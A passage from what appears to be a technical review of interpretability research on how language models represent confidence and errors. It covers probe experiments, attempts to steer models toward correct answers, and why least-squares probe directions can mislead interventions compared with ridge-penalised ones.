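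For 100 factual questions, researchers erased the subject's name by setting its embeddings to zero, then restored the original hidden state at one place at a time. If the same components produce the answer and the confidence that the probe measures, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both. Suppose erasing a name lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1, and a restoration brings it back to 0.5. That restoration recovers half of the lost probability, so it should also reverse half of the fall in the probe's output. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60 percent of the variation between places.

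Teplica and colleagues also removed the output of one layer component at a time and compared the changes in accuracy with the changes in the probe's output. The match was looser, with a median R² of 0.33, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that, at least for factual recall, a model's confidence may come mainly from the process that answers the question, without separate reasoning about uncertainty. They call this "uncertainty introspection".

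Some of the overlap would occur even if the model computed its confidence separately. Without the musician's name, a model lacks the information it needs both to name his instrument and to estimate whether its answer is correct. The analysis also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5 percent or less. These include its confident mistakes, where it gave a wrong answer a high probability but an accurate estimate of confidence would be low.

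The experiments also leave open whether the network uses the signal, since they show only what the probe's output depends on.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues instead argue that the model evaluates its answer in a partly separate step. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens were no better than chance at predicting which ones it would approve (AUROC 0.481), while its stated confidence reached 0.737. The two accounts may describe different moments. The *SCIURus* probe reads the hidden state before the model has an answer to evaluate, whereas the line break comes after the answer.

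Kumaran and colleagues also found that the probe direction for predicting approval was almost perpendicular to the one for predicting the model's success rate on a question. They take this as evidence that the two signals are independent, but the angle between two probes is weak evidence of whether they detect different things, because entries of real hidden states are correlated. If two entries always had equal values, for example, a probe that read only the first and a probe that read only the second would have perpendicular directions but make identical predictions.

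### Steering towards right answers

Most other attempts to improve answers by steering have failed. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can undo a bad move. Their probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. They steered along the probes' directions, along differences between average states, and along vectors optimised to make right answers more likely. When they steered the network's attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3 or 4 others. Steering did affect the network's behaviour, since it changed the length of the solutions and how often the network undid a move.

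*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently raised success on new questions. One, trained by reinforcement learning, increased the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no reliable gain in six code-writing diffusion models, which refine a whole text in stages.

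*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is an exception. It fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered six models on 617 others. In every model, the fitted direction changed accuracy by at least 4 percentage points more than the control directions did. On questions that invite misconceptions, a model may have both the true and the false answer available, and steering could change which one it gives. But an answer was scored as right if it shared more words with the reference right answers than with the wrong ones, so part of the effect could be a change of wording.

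### When the probe points in the wrong direction

Steering can also fail because the probe's coefficients are a poor guide to the direction the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in regression probes. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's coefficient is

coefficient = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

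where n is the number of training examples and λ is the ridge penalty. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance can turn a negligible covariance into a large coefficient.

Suppose there are 2,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One principal direction also has a standard deviation of 1 and a true covariance of 0.3 with the target, so its least-squares coefficient is 0.3. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target. By chance, its sample covariance with the target will typically be about 0.0002, and dividing this by its variance of 0.0001 gives a coefficient of about 2.2. This coefficient barely affects the predictions because the direction varies so little. But when the experimenter steers along the coefficients, the push is almost entirely in the unrelated direction, and its component in the related direction is only about 13 percent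 of its length. With a λ of 200, the coefficients become 0.27 and 0.002, and the push is almost entirely in the related direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using probes that predict people's birth years from their names. They replaced the component of one person's hidden state along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 both without intervention and after swapping along the least-squares direction. It fell to 7.1 with a ridge probe's direction and to 6.4 with a direction trained on the interventions.

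The least-squares probe still predicted well. When fitted on 80 percent of the names, it had an R² of about 0.62 on the rest, compared with 0.72 for the ridge probe. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, least squares predicted held-out data far better than ridge regression, but the least-squares direction again had almost no effect on the output. A high held-out R² therefore does not show that the probe has found a direction the network uses.

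An error probe is a regression on a continuous target, so the same problem applies to it. If an unpenalised error probe fails to steer the network, the network may still use the error signal along another direction. The theory does not cover correctness probes, which usually use logistic regression. It also doesn't imply that networks use only high-variance directions. Carmichael's GPT-2 probe, for example, lay almost entirely outside the directions of largest variance. The probe predicted loss on new text, but testing whether GPT-2 uses that signal would require an intervention.

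Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect in interventions instead of by prediction error. This is harder for an error probe. Replacing one birth year with another has a known correct result, but there is no known correct output for a network whose hidden state indicates an error of 4 degrees instead of 1. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what would count as using the signal. A language model should state lower confidence, and the weather network should move its forecast towards the seasonal average. As with prediction scores, she should choose the penalty on one set of cases and test it on another.
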